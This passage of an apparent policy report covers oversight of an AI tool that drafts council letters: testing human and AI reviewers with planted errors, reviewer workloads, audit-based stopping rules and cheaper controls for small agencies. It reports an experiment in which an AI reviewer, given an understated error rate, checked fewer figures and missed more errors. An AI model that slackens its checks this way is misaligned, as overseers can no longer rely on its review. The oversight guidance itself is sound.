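Retesting is easier with a fixed set of questions, like the ones GDS keeps for GOV.UK Chat. DTA's *Statement 26*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, notes that one test run may not show whether a system passes, because the same input can produce different outputs. Staff may need to run each question several times and set a minimum pass rate. For trials lasting months, *i.AI's approach to evaluation* suggests testing a "frozen snapshot" of the tool while developers keep improving the live version.

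### Testing reviewers and protecting their time

It is hard to write planted errors that test reviewers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted 100 errors into ten scientific papers for AI reviewers to find. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. To make the test harder, the researchers deleted text as well as adding mistakes. For instance, they cut the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. For the heating grant, the best planted error might be a letter that omits the 31 January deadline.

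The test also needs correct letters, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends counting false alarms as well as misses, and using new cases each time so that reviewers can't answer from memory. Nuclear plants similarly test their operators with simulated emergencies.

Poor results may simply mean reviewers are short of time. A reviewer who spends 8 minutes on each letter can check 45 in six hours. If a manager sets a target of 90, each check shrinks to 4 minutes, and the share of wrong letters rises from 3% to 5.5% in Lijo's model. Both the ICO and ACUS call for giving reviewers enough time, and ACUS adds that a system that puts too much weight on speed may overlook inaccurate decisions. The council could set a maximum number of letters per reviewer per day, and send out fewer letters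 when reviewers are off sick.

Reviewers should also know how often the tool is wrong. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the error rate in drafts was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may react differently, but an understated error rate is unlikely to make them more careful.

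### Who can stop the tool

A limit is useful only if someone acts when the tool exceeds it. Suppose auditors recheck 100 random letters each month, and the council has agreed to pause the tool if eight or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 3%, the council will pause the tool by chance in about one month in a hundred. If the rate rises to 10%, there is a 79% chance in any one month that the council will pause it. A single serious error, such as a wrong appeal deadline, should lead to an investigation even if the month's total is below eight.

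One named person should have the authority to pause the tool. Boban expects senior owners to make the "go/no-go" decision before launch, and the same person could apply the stopping rule after it. That person should not run the audit if they also promised the savings. ACUS recommends protecting quality reviewers from pressure by the people whose work they assess.

If the council stops using the AI, it also needs another way to write the letters. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long staff could do the work manually while developers fix the fault. This works only if staff still know how to do the job, and Boban warns that they may lose the skill. The council could have each caseworker write a few letters a month without AI, which would keep them in practice and keep its figures for manual work up to date.

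### When the controls cost more than the tool saves

A small agency could fairly object that these checks would use up the time it hopes to save. Auditing 300 letters at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. That adds only 0.6 minutes per letter for a council that sends 10,000 letters a year, but 12.5 minutes per letter for one that sends 480, out of a saving of 15.6 minutes. Writing a test plan and planting errors would take more time.

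The objection is valid for the full set of controls, but a small agency doesn't need all of them. ACUS notes that reviewing every case may suit agencies with few cases. If staff already check all 480 letters and log their corrections, the only extra work is finding the errors they miss. A colleague could recheck five letters a month, or 60 a year, which adds 2.5 minutes per letter. If all 60 were clean, the agency could conclude only that the rate of letters with missed errors is probably below 5%, but that would still be much more useful than having no estimate.

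Agencies can also share the work of checking. Ten councils with the same tool could each recheck 30 letters and have a sample of 300 between them. The combined sample would reveal faults in the tool, but not faults in one council's own rules or pages. London's councils have already shared some legal work in this way. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a review by the law firm Shoosmiths of what data protection law requires of human oversight, covers all of them.

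Some agencies could extend checks they already do. For example, state and federal teams in the US review a random sample of unemployment benefit decisions every quarter, and could record whether staff used AI on each one. In Australia, DTA (2025) plans to build its AI standard into agencies' existing risk and assurance processes.

The amount of testing should also depend on the possible harm. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) explains that teams using the UK framework can choose tests based on the type of system, its use and the risk. A tool that corrects typos in internal emails needs little more than a named owner and somewhere to report problems.

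But a wrongful refusal from a village council harms a family as much as one from a city does. If a small council can't check AI-drafted refusals properly, it should write them without AI and use AI for its meeting notices instead.
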